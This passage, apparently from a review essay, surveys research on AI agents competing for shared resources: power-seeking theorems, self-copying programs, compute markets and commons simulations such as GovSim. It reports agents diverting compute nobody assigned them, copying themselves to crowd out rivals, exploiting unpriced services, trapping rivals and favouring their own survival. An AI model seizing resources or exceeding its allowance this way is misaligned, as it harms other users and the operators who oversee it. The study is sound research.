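In a later experiment Harris used a maze of 31 cells, and this time he compared agents that could overlap with agents that could not. The no-overlap rule had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents:

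| | Agents may overlap | No two agents on one cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short planning horizon | POWER negatively correlated | less negative: both do worse when adjacent, so both prefer to keep apart |
| Long planning horizon | negative, but less so than for short horizons | more negative: the AI gains from being able to trap the other in a dead end |

The far-sighted AI had its highest POWER when it stood two steps from the mouth of a corridor with the person-agent inside. Harris was surprised that this position became valuable fairly suddenly as he lengthened the planning horizon. Standing there is the closest thing in these experiments to cutting a rival off from a supply. Harris calls his conclusions anecdotal because he drew them from a handful of the hundreds of runs he made, and a maze with two agents differs greatly from a market with thousands.

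The frozen opponent is a more serious limit for studying rivals of equal strength. The person-agent learns its behavior while the AI moves at random, and cannot change it once the AI has learned to exploit it. It never learns to stay out of the corridor, block the AI in return or offer it a deal. This is also why the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the other agent stood. Harris froze the opponent deliberately, to model an AI that learns much faster than people do. Modeling equals would also be technically harder, since a game between them can have several equilibria and POWER would then depend on which one the players reach. The figure of −0.5 therefore describes a fast learner facing a slow one, not two equals such as delivery robots running the same software.

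### What rivals change in the argument

An agent acting alone can leave a resource where it is until it needs it. Suppose the translator will need processor time next week that is worth 10 to it, and reserving that time today costs 3. If no other agent wants the time, the translator can wait and pay nothing. If there is a chance p that another agent takes the time first, waiting is worth 10(1 − p) and reserving is worth 7, so the translator should reserve once p exceeds 0.3. Its reservation then gives other agents more reason to reserve early, much as withdrawals in a bank run give other depositors more reason to withdraw. Fishing boats face a similar problem. In the lake where the stock doubles, a tonne that a lone boat leaves behind becomes two tonnes for that boat next year. If ten boats share the catch, each can expect only a fifth of a tonne back for every tonne it leaves, so it does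 better to land the fish now.

When agents compete, resources also serve as protection. An agent working alone needs only enough compute for its task, and anything beyond that is useless. Among rivals, a reserve also lets an agent outbid the others, sit out a shortage or keep running when somebody floods the service. How much it needs then depends on how much the others have, so no fixed amount is enough. This could happen even between agents with the same goal. If neither can check what the other wants, each may hold spare compute in case the other turns out to be unreliable. Harris's AI never faces that uncertainty, because it trains against behaviour that is already fixed.

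However, rivals can make taking resources unattractive or offer something better. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, gives an early model of the choice between dealing with others and taking from them. As Thorstad (2024) describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, a single superintelligent agent divides its resources among the regions of a universe to maximise their total value over a fixed number of steps. Resources it spends in a region may yield new ones. The agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and it strictly prefers to do so if it can use the resources better elsewhere. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both researchers worked, concludes that such agents cooperate only as long as cooperation gains them more than they could get by force or other means.

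A hypothetical example shows how quickly that condition can change. A neighbour holds processor time worth 100, and an agent would gain 20 by trading for it. An attempt to seize the time would succeed half the time and cost 40 either way, for an expected gain of 10, so the agent trades. If better tools raise the chance of success to 90% and cut the cost to 10, the expected gain from seizing rises to 80, while the gain from trading is still 20. The neighbour can deter an attack by raising its cost, either with better security or with a credible threat to stop trading for good. But security costs money too, and two agents that keep improving their attacks and defences are in a race.

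The model has one decision maker, so it describes what a strong agent would prefer but not what several equally strong agents would settle on. One complication is that agents can form coalitions. Suppose agents A, B and C have 90 units of compute in total, and any two can overpower the third and split all 90. If A and B agree on 45 each, C can offer A 50 and keep 40. B would then have nothing, so it can offer C 45 and keep 45. Some pair can always improve on the current division, so no division lasts unless something outside the game enforces it, such as a provider that refuses to move compute between accounts.

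The risk of taking a bigger share can also outweigh the gain. For the agent described earlier, whose options have random values between 0 and 1, going from ten options to eleven raises its POWER by less than 0.01, while being shut down would cut it to 1/2. A shutdown risk of just under 2% is enough to cancel the gain. An agent with two options that could get a third would accept a risk of up to one in three. On this measure, well-supplied agents have the most to lose from a fight, and agents with few options are more dangerous because they would accept more risk. There could be many such agents if they have to pay their own running costs and stop when the money runs out. Simulated survival games put language models in that position.

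Tarsney also concludes, more broadly, that when a choice opens some possibilities and closes others, as most real choices do, no general notion of power can predict which option an unknown agent is more likely to take. He proves this with a choice between two kinds of influence over four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any outcome it likes, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any outcome to a probability of 1/2, with the remaining three at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers to rule out the disaster, because that makes success certain, while the boost gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. So we can't call either option "more power" in a way that predicts an agent's choice unless we know how easily the agent is satisfied.

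He thinks the thesis predicts much more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. It may predict rather little in a world of many comparable powers, where seeking more power is risky and rules out other good things. Many competing agents would be in roughly that situation. But his argument is about large bids for power. Asking for one more processor on an open account carries little risk and rules out nothing else, so his argument doesn't weaken the case for expecting agents to do that.

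Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they will order any topping one of them suggests. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. He expects power to be at least partly rivalrous once agents want different things and won't defer, but he leaves open when an agent that seeks power would also seek to disempower others. Stavrianos suspects, but has not proved, that players with identical rewards can all have as much power as possible at once. Thorstad, citing Gallow, notes that destroying a rival can even reduce an agent's options because it leaves fewer others to interact with.

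### How much seeking it takes to ruin a commons

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI agents would pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the theorems support at most much weaker claims, such as that agents would keep their options open or resist being switched off. Most people seek money but very few seek world domination, and he sees no reason why wanting some power should grow into wanting all of it.

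However, AI agents could ruin a shared resource more easily than they could overthrow humanity. Overuse only requires many agents that each want somewhat more than their share, a claim Thorstad disputes much less. None of the eleven agents in the pool game wants to dominate anything, yet together they lose most of what the pool could have earned them.

Even a modest concern for the other agents, on the other hand, would recover most of what selfishness wastes. If each of the eleven agents counts a loss to any other agent as one fifth as bad as an equal loss of its own, each takes 0.86 of a unit instead of 1, and together they earn 24 instead of 11, out of a possible 36. If they count the others' losses at half their own, they earn 33.

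Whether AI agents have such concern is an empirical question, and Thorstad is fairly hopeful. He points out that language models already show a good grasp of ordinary morality. He told GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. In his earlier paper, he makes the related complaint that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to see why they shouldn't.

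A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it does when it has a job to finish, and agents have since diverted computing power that nobody assigned to them. The question was also about harm to people, and an agent that would never hurt a person might still take the last free processor from another program, especially if it can't tell that a user is waiting on that program.

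## Theory of growth, selection and prices among competing programs

Even if nearly all AI agents care about one another, as Thorstad hopes, a population that can copy itself may still become grasping, because agents that hold back leave fewer copies than those that don't. This argument requires only one lineage that copies freely, whatever the other agents want. Economists' standard reply is that somebody should own the scarce resource and charge for it.

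### Copying until nothing is left over

Suppose a provider has 1,000 processor hours a day and shares them equally, free of charge, among all the agents that ask. Each agent needs 2 hours a day for upkeep, such as checking messages and reloading its memory. It can use up to 18 more hours on jobs that pay $1 an hour.

| Agents | Hours each | Paid work each | Earnings of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
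| 50 | 20 | 18 | $900 |
| 100 | 10 | 8 | $800 |
| 250 | 4 | 2 | $500 |
| 500 | 2 | 0 | $0 |

Beyond 50 agents, every extra copy costs the group $2 a day, but it still pays whoever makes it, as in the pool game.

Now suppose that 99 of the 100 agents never copy themselves, but one copies itself every day, as do all its copies. After a week, it and its copies number 128, more than the other 99. On the ninth day the population passes 500 and no agent earns anything. If all 100 had copied themselves daily, this would have happened on the third day, so the 99 agents delay the collapse by six days by not copying themselves.

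### Hanson's colonists

The economist Robin Hanson studied this kind of selection among interstellar colonists in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so each goes to whoever lands first. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary and that colonies act independently, and asks which behaviour prevails at the front of the wave of colonisation after a very long time.

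In his model, a colony that has gathered resources R can expect G = R/(C × A) successors, where C is the cost of launching one seed and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. Colonists at the front move as fast as they can while keeping G at 1 or more. Their speed is the distance between successive colonies divided by the time between landings.

Suppose a colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every year. The next oasis is 10 light years away, the trip takes 20 years, and one seed in 1,000 survives it. A colony that launches after 10 years has 1,024 seeds and produces about one successor on average. A colony that waits 14 years averages 16 successors, but its lineage advances 10 light years every 34 years instead of every 30. After a thousand years it is about 39 light years behind, and others have already claimed the oases ahead. A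 colony that launches after nine years would move faster, but it averages only half a successor, so its lineage dies out.

Hanson's first result is that at a stable front, on average only one of all the seeds launched from an oasis survives to colonise another. This acts as a zero-profit condition, because if a colony could expect more than one successor, some lineage would pull ahead by giving up the surplus to leave earlier or fly farther. Nearly everything a colony at the front produces therefore goes into seeds that die on the way. Colonists also devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. If the risk of loss is the same at every point of the trip, halving that risk lets a million seeds do as well as a trillion plain ones.

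However, Hanson's colonists use only resources that grow fast enough to support an early launch, and they leave the rest. He compares them to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and spares the thick trunks, and suggests that a wave of colonists could have passed through our region and left most of its starlight unused.

If a colony in the example spends half its resources on living well, it needs one more doubling before it can launch. Each generation then takes 31 years instead of 30, so the lineage expands about 3% more slowly. This would be a small sacrifice if colonies could reserve the oases they were heading for. But when every oasis goes to the first arrival, the slower lineage eventually loses nearly all of them. Much of the waste therefore comes from the lack of property rights.

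Hanson (1998), replying to a question on a mailing list, doubted that anyone could enforce such rights at the front. He thought they could only slow the wave down, and that the cost of catching colonists who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. *Space races* raises a different objection, that Hanson's result depends on many generations of short hops, whereas settlers who travel very long distances would go through only a few generations. That objection doesn't apply to software, which can copy itself often enough, but enforcement is easier for software because a cloud company doesn't have to chase an agent that runs on the company's machines.

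### Tierra: selection among real programs

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which the biologist Thomas Ray let programs compete. Its memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one 80-instruction program that only copied itself. The system gave each program a slice of processor time in turn and introduced occasional errors, so some copies differed from their parents. Once the memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that made many errors.

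About 375 programs filled the memory, and from then on a program typically copied itself once before the system deleted it. A full memory has room for only about one copy per program, so this doesn't confirm Hanson's theory. The contests between variants are better evidence. One variant needed about 40% more instructions than normal to make a copy, and a more efficient rival wiped it out in under a million instructions.

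Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. One was 45 instructions long and had no copying code, so it ran a neighbour's. Ray's system prevented programs from overwriting one another, but any program could read and run another's code. The parasites did not harm their hosts directly but competed with them for space. When parasites became too common, many could not find a host nearby and died, and the hosts recovered.

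In other runs, programs evolved that took over a parasite's processor time to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Some of their descendants became shorter by relying on neighbours of the same kind to complete their copying, and even shorter programs then exploited that cooperation. Each new kind of exploitation used something that Ray's rules left unprotected.

Whoever set the rule for sharing processor time also had a large influence on which programs survived. When every program got the same slice, short programs had the advantage. When longer programs got more than their proportional share, programs grew, in one run to over 23,000 instructions. Selection therefore didn't push towards one fixed result.

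Ray designed Tierra's first program only to copy itself, so Tierra can't show whether agents built on language models would copy themselves. Its programs also had no way to earn money or pay for anything. They received new processor time each round, so they could crowd one another out but could not use up the supply.

### Programs that pay for what they use

Some computer scientists have tried to run computers as markets. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposes that processor time and storage should have owners, who charge every program that uses them. Each program passes its costs on to the program or person it serves, and may add a fee, so the final user pays for all the work. The price of an input reflects what other programs would pay for it, so a program that sells its output for more than its inputs cost is adding value, even if it has no other information about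 the system.

Programmers already prevented programs from tampering with one another's data, which Miller and Drexler describe as reinventing property rights. They wanted to extend this protection to resources by making each program accountable for the costs it creates. Tierra protected programs' memory from tampering but gave them processor time for free. Miller and Drexler also point out that a computer system can make it impossible to break a rule, whereas a legal system can only punish people who break one. Hanson's colonists have no way to make rules unbreakable. The companion paper *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) proposes auctions for processor time and negotiation for storage.

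Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built *Spawn*, a market for computing time on a network of office workstations. Programs bid for the next slice of time on machines whose users were away. The bids were secret, and the highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. If three programs bid 10, 7 and 4, the winner pays 7. Because a program's own bid doesn't set the price it pays, it does best to bid what the slice is worth to it. If it bids more, it may pay more than the slice is worth, and if it bids less, it may lose a slice it could have bought for less than that. When nobody was waiting, the time was free, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor.

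In Spawn, a program could split into many parts that ran on different machines, but it had to divide its funds among them. Ten copies with a tenth of the money each could buy no more than one program with all of it, whereas under free sharing every copy claims a new share. Programs also used prices to decide when to split further and when to shrink.

Dividing the funds limits copying as long as users supply the money. An agent that earns its own money can pay for copies out of its profits, so the limit depends on prices. Suppose the provider in the earlier example auctions its 1,000 hours instead of giving them away. An agent needs 20 hours to earn $18, so it makes a profit if an hour costs less than 90 cents and loses money if it costs more. While agents make a profit, more copies join the bidding, until the price settles at 90 cents. At that price, 50 agents earn $900 a day and pay all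 of it to the provider.

Selection has still reduced the agents' profits to zero, but the provider now has the $900 that free sharing would have wasted on upkeep.

A charge also prevents overuse in the pool game. If the eleven agents pay about 5.45 per unit, they take 6 units in total, which is the best amount, and the pool yields 36 instead of 11. The owner collects nearly 33 of that, and the agents' joint earnings drop from 11 to about 3.3. Agents therefore have a reason to resist the charge, even though it benefits the group, unless they get some of the money back. A fixed payment of about 3 to each agent would leave them all better off than without the charge. An owner that cares only about its own income would charge 6 per unit, and total use would be 5.5 units, still close to the best amount.

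Waldspurger and colleagues worried that markets among programs might be less stable than markets among people, because programs differ less from one another and decide much faster. Earlier studies had found large swings and chaotic behaviour in such systems. Waldspurger and colleagues still concluded that market methods can work in a real network. But according to *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets*, 17 years of research had not produced any commercially or freely available system that allocates computing resources through a market.

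### What a price leaves in place

Charging for processor hours doesn't stop agents from buying extra hours just to finish first. If a $100 job goes to the fastest agent, then in the contest model the agents' total spending approaches $100. Auctioning the place at the front of the queue sends that money to a seller who can use it, whereas competing through extra computation uses it up in electricity and hardware wear.

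Tomašev and colleagues expect something similar in bargaining, with personal assistants negotiating faster and faster to get their users better deals. They call this high-frequency negotiation, after high-frequency trading. They suggest that the extra compute and energy could be seen as going toward building consensus. That is reasonable if the extra rounds lead to better agreements. If two assistants double their rounds and reach the same terms, their users have paid for the extra rounds without getting a better deal.

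A price also gives resources to whoever has the most money. Spawn did this by design, using funding as a form of priority. If agents bid the price of an hour of computer time up from 30 to 90 cents, a student running a physics simulation pays three times as much, even though no hour is wasted.

Tomašev and colleagues propose equal budgets to prevent this. They judge the result by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test, which an auction passes if no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose two users have 100 credits each. One spends 80 on a priority slot and 20 on ordinary hours, and the other spends everything on ordinary hours. If neither would swap, the auction passes, even though their purchases differ.

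Copying is also a problem here. If ten users have equal budgets and one of them opens ten more accounts, that user controls 11 of the 20 budgets. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, such as an iris scan or vouching by people already verified. They also acknowledge that people who don't have agents, or don't want agents bidding for them, would need another way to have their preferences counted.

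Side effects are harder to price. Miller and Drexler say that activities inside a computational system need not cause pollution or affect programs that haven't consented. This may be true within the system, but the processors run on electricity. Suppose competing providers can add capacity for 30 cents an hour and do so until the last hour sells for 30 cents. If producing that hour also does 5 cents of damage to people near the power station, it costs society 35 cents and is worth 30, so society loses 5 cents even though every agent has paid its bill in full.

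### Keeping the agents' economy partly separate

Tomašev and colleagues also ask how closely the agents' economy should be connected to the human one. They use "permeability" for how much events in one can affect the other. Their main worry is contagion, and they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that many people attribute to automated trading. One way to reduce the risk is to give agents their own currency and regulate its exchange for ordinary money, with some human oversight. They don't recommend sealing off the agents' economy, because it would be useless to people.

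Controlling the exchange could also limit copying, because agents would need permission to spend their earnings on the processor time that copies require. But no single company decides how permeable the economy is, and customers may leave a company that restricts its agents if its competitors don't. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless something changes, a highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident. They recommend small trials first, such as managing a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles.

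### Whether paying agents share a commons

Compute sold at a market price is not a commons. Each agent pays roughly what the next bidder would have paid, and agents that can't cover the price stop buying. Many agents may make compute expensive for everyone else, but they won't ruin the supply. However, several of the other resources they use are still unpriced.

Some pools are unpriced because charging for them isn't worth the trouble. The economist Ronald Coase explained that companies exist because advertising, negotiating and accounting for every transaction costs money. Miller and Drexler apply this to programs, which they expect to form "firms" that use few prices internally, because even the simplest accounting would cost too much for small enough transactions. Twenty agents that draw on one company quota are in this position, since only the company pays the market price.

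When a price adjusts too slowly to changes in demand, the resource temporarily becomes a commons. If a provider charges a fixed rate per model call and demand suddenly doubles, the rate no longer determines who gets served. The provider has to reject or delay requests, and the agents that retry fastest may get in first. Free web services have this problem all the time.

Selection makes these gaps more important. In the example with auctioned hours, every agent breaks even at 90 cents an hour. Suppose one agent finds a free public service that will do its 2 hours of upkeep. It then buys only 18 hours a day, for $16.20, and makes a profit of $1.80, which it can spend on copies. The copies bid the price up to $1, where they break even and agents that pay for their own upkeep lose $2 a day. Eventually about 55 agents that use the free service fill the provider's machines, and whoever runs that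 service does 110 hours of unpaid work a day. Finding something free is a bigger advantage when agents have to pay more of their other costs.

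## Experiments in which AI agents share a stock that can run out

When a shared resource has no price, whether it lasts depends on how much each agent chooses to take. The theories assume that agents take whatever serves them best, and researchers have been testing this since 2017 by giving AI agents a simulated orchard, lake or battery to share. The earliest agents learned by trial and error, while later ones are language models that read the rules and usually talk to one another.

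### Learners that stripped an orchard

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and comes to prefer the ones that bring reward. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had two such learners collect apples, each worth a point, on a small grid. Either player could fire a beam that removed the other for a while after two hits, but firing itself earned no points. The learners seldom fired when apples grew back quickly, but fired often when apples were scarce or removal lasted longer. The apples grew back on a timer however many the players took, so the players could not use up the supply.

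In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents collected apples that grew back faster when more apples were nearby, and a bare patch stayed bare until the game restarted. A single agent learned to harvest without stripping the map, but a group did not. At first the group's members wandered at random and collected plenty. After about 900 games they had become so good at finding apples that they emptied the map roughly halfway through each game. At the lowest point in training, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at first.

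Then the agents discovered the beam, which in this version removed its target for 25 steps. With fewer agents on the map, the apples recovered, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level. In another run, only one of twelve agents had a beam. It kept the others out of a territory, harvested there sustainably and ended up with more apples than they did. Inequality also rose on maps with areas that were easy to defend. The agents in these runs had not learned to share. The stock survived because some agents kept others away from it, much as a company might reserve a charging station for its own robots.

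### GovSim: five language models and a lake

The 2017 agents could not talk and had no knowledge of fishing or fairness, whereas language models are trained on a great deal of text about both. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether that training helps, using a simulation called GovSim. In it, five agents, all running on the same model, manage a shared resource for up to twelve simulated months.

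The fishery version uses a lake like the one in the ten-boat example, which holds up to 100 tonnes, but the remaining fish double every month instead of every year. Every month, each agent privately decides how much to catch. The program carries out all the catches at once and reveals them, and the agents then discuss whatever they like. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it never recovers. The other two versions use the same arithmetic. In the pasture version, shepherds decide how many sheep to graze on 100 hectares, and each sheep eats a hectare a month. In the pollution version, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1% of the water.

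Suppose the lake is full, four agents catch 10 tonnes each and the fifth catches 30. That leaves 30 tonnes, which grow to 60. The group can now take only 30 a month, or 6 each, without shrinking the stock further. If everyone catches 6 a month for the remaining eleven months, the greedy agent ends the year with 96 tonnes, compared with 120 if all five had kept to 10. The greedy agent comes out ahead only if the others make up for its excess. If they catch nothing in the second month while it takes 10, the lake is full again by the third month, and the greedy agent finishes the year with 140 tonnes and the others with 110 each.

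Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version, for 15 runs per model. They counted a run as a survival if the resource lasted the full twelve months.

| Model | Runs survived, of 15 | Average months survived | Average total per agent, of a possible 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 | 36 |
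| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight others | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

A total of 20 is one fifth of a full lake, so five agents that average 20 have usually emptied it in the first month. They gave up five sixths of what they could have had. Many of the weaker models did this in almost every run, and no model kept the resource going in all 15. The table covers old models and shouldn't be taken as a description of current ones.

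Piatti and colleagues found that agents running on the four best models overused the resource by 22% more when they were prevented from talking (the paper's introduction gives 21%). Most of the talk was about agreeing on limits or explaining the situation, and only about 1% of messages made excuses or threatened consequences. The 1% figure comes from a language model that sorted the messages and agreed with a human reader 72% of the time.

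It helped even more to add one sentence telling each agent that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody did that?" On average, it added four months of survival and 29 units to each agent's total. But the sentence also gave the sustainable amount as a number, recalculated for the current stock. The improvement could have come from agents that had the right moral attitude but couldn't do the sum, or from agents that simply copied the number. The experiment can't show which happened.

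The agreements were also fragile. Piatti and colleagues ran four GPT-4o agents together for three months, then added a fifth, which they told to maximise its own profit and not to care about the others. The stock survived in 5 of 15 runs, down from 8 of 15 without the newcomer. In some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

### What newer models do

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) is the closest successor to GovSim. It uses the same fishery with eight later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and 40 runs in each condition. Each agent now needs 7 tonnes a round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short. The five agents need 35 tonnes in total and a full lake can supply 50 indefinitely, so they can all meet their needs without depleting it. Even so, at least one agent starved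 or the lake collapsed in nearly half the runs. Some agents were still fishing after twelve rounds in 72.5% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o in GovSim. The comparison favours the newer models, because GPT-4o's figure also covers two other versions that Piatti and colleagues found harder than the fishery.

Rehm also let agents write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. Laws could cap catches, impose fines, move fish between accounts or expel a member. With laws, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the gain is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Laws did little to prevent starvation when the lake shrank. In the harshest version, the lake's yield fell to 28 tonnes a round, enough for four of the five agents, and at least one agent starved in 39 of the 40 runs.

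The agents often drafted laws that would have saved the rest by expelling someone, but they voted them down. Of the laws whose preview named the agent to be expelled, 1.6% passed. Rehm then put one expulsion law to a vote in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55% when the expulsion would come only in some later crisis. When the group started with a stockpile of 100 tonnes, nobody starved in 11 of 40 runs, and in ten of those all five agents stayed.

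In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested when agents stop restraining their use of a shared resource. Four copies of one model play households that share a battery-like energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each household needs 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night beyond its own supplies, or 11 in total. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full, and the researchers varied the refill rate. The agents could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken. The researchers told them to keep their own electricity running and warned that heavy use could reduce everyone's future capacity.

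GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the reserve healthy when it could replace at least 11 kilowatt-hours a round. When it could replace at most 9.17, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. The difference of 1.83 kilowatt-hours is less than half a kilowatt-hour per household, out of a night's demand of 10, so a small cut by each household would have covered it while the reserve was in good condition. Instead, the households met nearly all their early demand, and almost all the shortages came in the second half of the run.

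In a common-pool study by Gupta and colleagues, which appeared at a 2026 conference on autonomous agents, the agents were not told the formula that linked effort to earnings and had to infer it from results. They could punish one another, observe how richer agents behaved, and vote on a shared rule. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds. In a lake that regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1 often lasted all 50 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30. Some agents that began with instructions to protect the lake starved because they caught too little, mainly those running on smaller models. In a lake that regrew slowly, most differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance.

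In *MASTOC-LLM*, Tuoti (2026) has three agents add or remove cows on a common pasture. The pasture collapsed in four recurring ways, which he labels cooperative paralysis, defection cascade, overshoot-panic and hybrid architecture failure. The timing of the collapses depended on how many past rounds the agents remembered, whether they could send messages and how developers had trained the underlying model. Tuoti calls the experiments preliminary, and they have had no independent review. Like the other studies, they suggest that a collapse can have several causes.

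### Why agents empty a stock

An agent may take too much because it cannot work out the sustainable amount, because it expects the others to take the stock anyway, or because it doesn't care what happens to the others. A calculator would help with the first problem, a credible agreement with the second and a fine with the third.

Poor calculation explains the worst results of 2024. Piatti and colleagues gave each model short test problems and compared its scores with how long it survived in the simulation. The strongest correlation was with a test of choosing a sustainable catch without any discussion, which accounted for 92% of the variation in survival. Even the best models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. The correlation doesn't prove that poor arithmetic was the cause, because the test is nearly the same as the simulation and better models tend to do better on every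 test. But an agent that empties a lake in its first month gives up 100 of a possible 120 tonnes, so it plainly hasn't thought about its own interests either.

The effect of agents' expectations about each other is harder to isolate, because even an agent that calculates well has reason to take the fish now if it expects the others to empty the lake. The orchard gives the cleanest comparison, because the same kind of learner managed the apples well alone and badly in a group. Conversation in GovSim probably helped partly by letting agents learn what the others planned, but it also let the agents that were better at the calculation explain it. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would tell agents truthfully that the others will each take 10 tonnes and see whether they still take more.

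The clearest evidence for indifference comes from a game with no stock to run out. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round, which they could keep or put in a common fund. The game increased the fund by 60% and divided it equally among its members. If all seven share one fund, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, which gives each agent 32 tokens, but an agent earns more than that by keeping its tokens while the others contribute. Each round, agents also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option.

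Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people do in a similar experiment. The other three ordinary models gave about 14 or 15. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), gave 5.4. It correctly explained that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff in a group where nobody could punish it.

The paper's results are less clear evidence that reasoning makes models selfish than its title implies. OpenAI's o3-mini gave more tokens as its reasoning setting rose, from 9.3 at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run. The agents in that run punished one another so much that they earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 that everyone would have had if nobody had given or punished.

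In newer studies, extended reasoning has helped agents more often than not. In the energy experiment, it reduced how far the reserve fell below its best level for refilling by more than three quarters for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4-mini or Grok-4.3. In the harshest lake, Rehm's agents avoided starvation in 27.5% of runs when they reasoned at length, up from 2.5%, but every run that avoided starvation involved expelling someone. DeepSeek-R1, which lasted longest in the quickly regrowing lake, is also a reasoning model. More thinking therefore seems to help an agent pursue whatever it is already inclined to pursue, including its own survival.

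Selfishness alone doesn't explain the drained reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four entirely selfish households would preserve the reserve if each valued next round's electricity at 95% of this round's, because each would suffer from its loss. At 90%, they would drain it about as badly as the models did. The models thus behaved like selfish households that put too little value on future electricity. The researchers add that poor planning, misunderstanding of how the reserve refills, or failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. Their calculation considers only fixed habits, such as always requesting the same fraction of one's need, so selfish households with more sophisticated strategies might behave differently.

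Some results show agents putting themselves ahead of others. Qwen 3.5 122B, one of the models in Rehm's study, voted for its own expulsion law 85% of the time when the preview named another agent and 3% of the time when it named Qwen itself. But in a separate test in the harshest conditions, one added sentence raised the rate at which models approved their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Because wording can have such a large effect, it is hard to say how much any model cares about the group.

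### Choosing as if everyone will choose the same

An agent that assumes the others will do whatever it does, like the copies that earned the full 36 in the pool game, does not have to guess what they will take. Economists call the outcome of such reasoning a Kantian equilibrium, after Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) builds this assumption into a learning program. Ordinary programs of this kind keep a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. A Kant-Q agent updates its table only after rounds in which all the agents happened to choose the same action. It learns what happens if everyone catches 10 tonnes or everyone catches 20, but never how much it could gain by catching 20 while the others catch 10. In the GovSim fishery, groups of up to 200 such agents sustained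 the stock with equal catches, while the learning methods used for comparison did worse.

For this to work, each agent needs a signal showing whether all the others acted alike. Large groups also need a shared source of random numbers so that they try the same new action together. Without one, 200 agents each picking at random between two actions would all pick the same one about once in 2^199 rounds. The method also doesn't prevent cheating. If one agent takes more than the rest, the others learn nothing from that round, and Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are vulnerable to this. The method suits a company that runs and controls 200 copies of one program, but it would do little for a public web service that strangers' agents also use.

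Researchers can also give language models the same idea as an instruction. Samoylenko's *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 workshop paper, uses a commons game modelled on several agents that share limited computing resources on local machines. Of the experiments in this section, it is the closest to agents sharing actual compute. The study compares agents that maximise their own payoff, agents prompted to reason in Kant's way, and mixtures of the two. The Kantian agents could reproduce Kant's reasoning to some extent, and Samoylenko thinks it may be useful in practice. But the findings are among the most tentative in this section, because the results depended on how the prompt described a Kantian agent and weaker models seemed to do better in some cases.

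### From a simulated lake to a shared quota

Most of the experiments with language models used between three and seven agents. Restraint is harder to sustain in larger groups, as in the pool game, and conversation takes more computation because every agent must read what all the others say. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues replaced conversation with a vote, which needs only two model calls per agent each round. Voting helped, and groups that could both vote and learn from richer agents lasted 21 rounds on average, compared with about 16 for groups that could do neither. A vote may not restrain a thousand agents owned by strangers, since an agent could ignore the result or cast several votes by opening several accounts.

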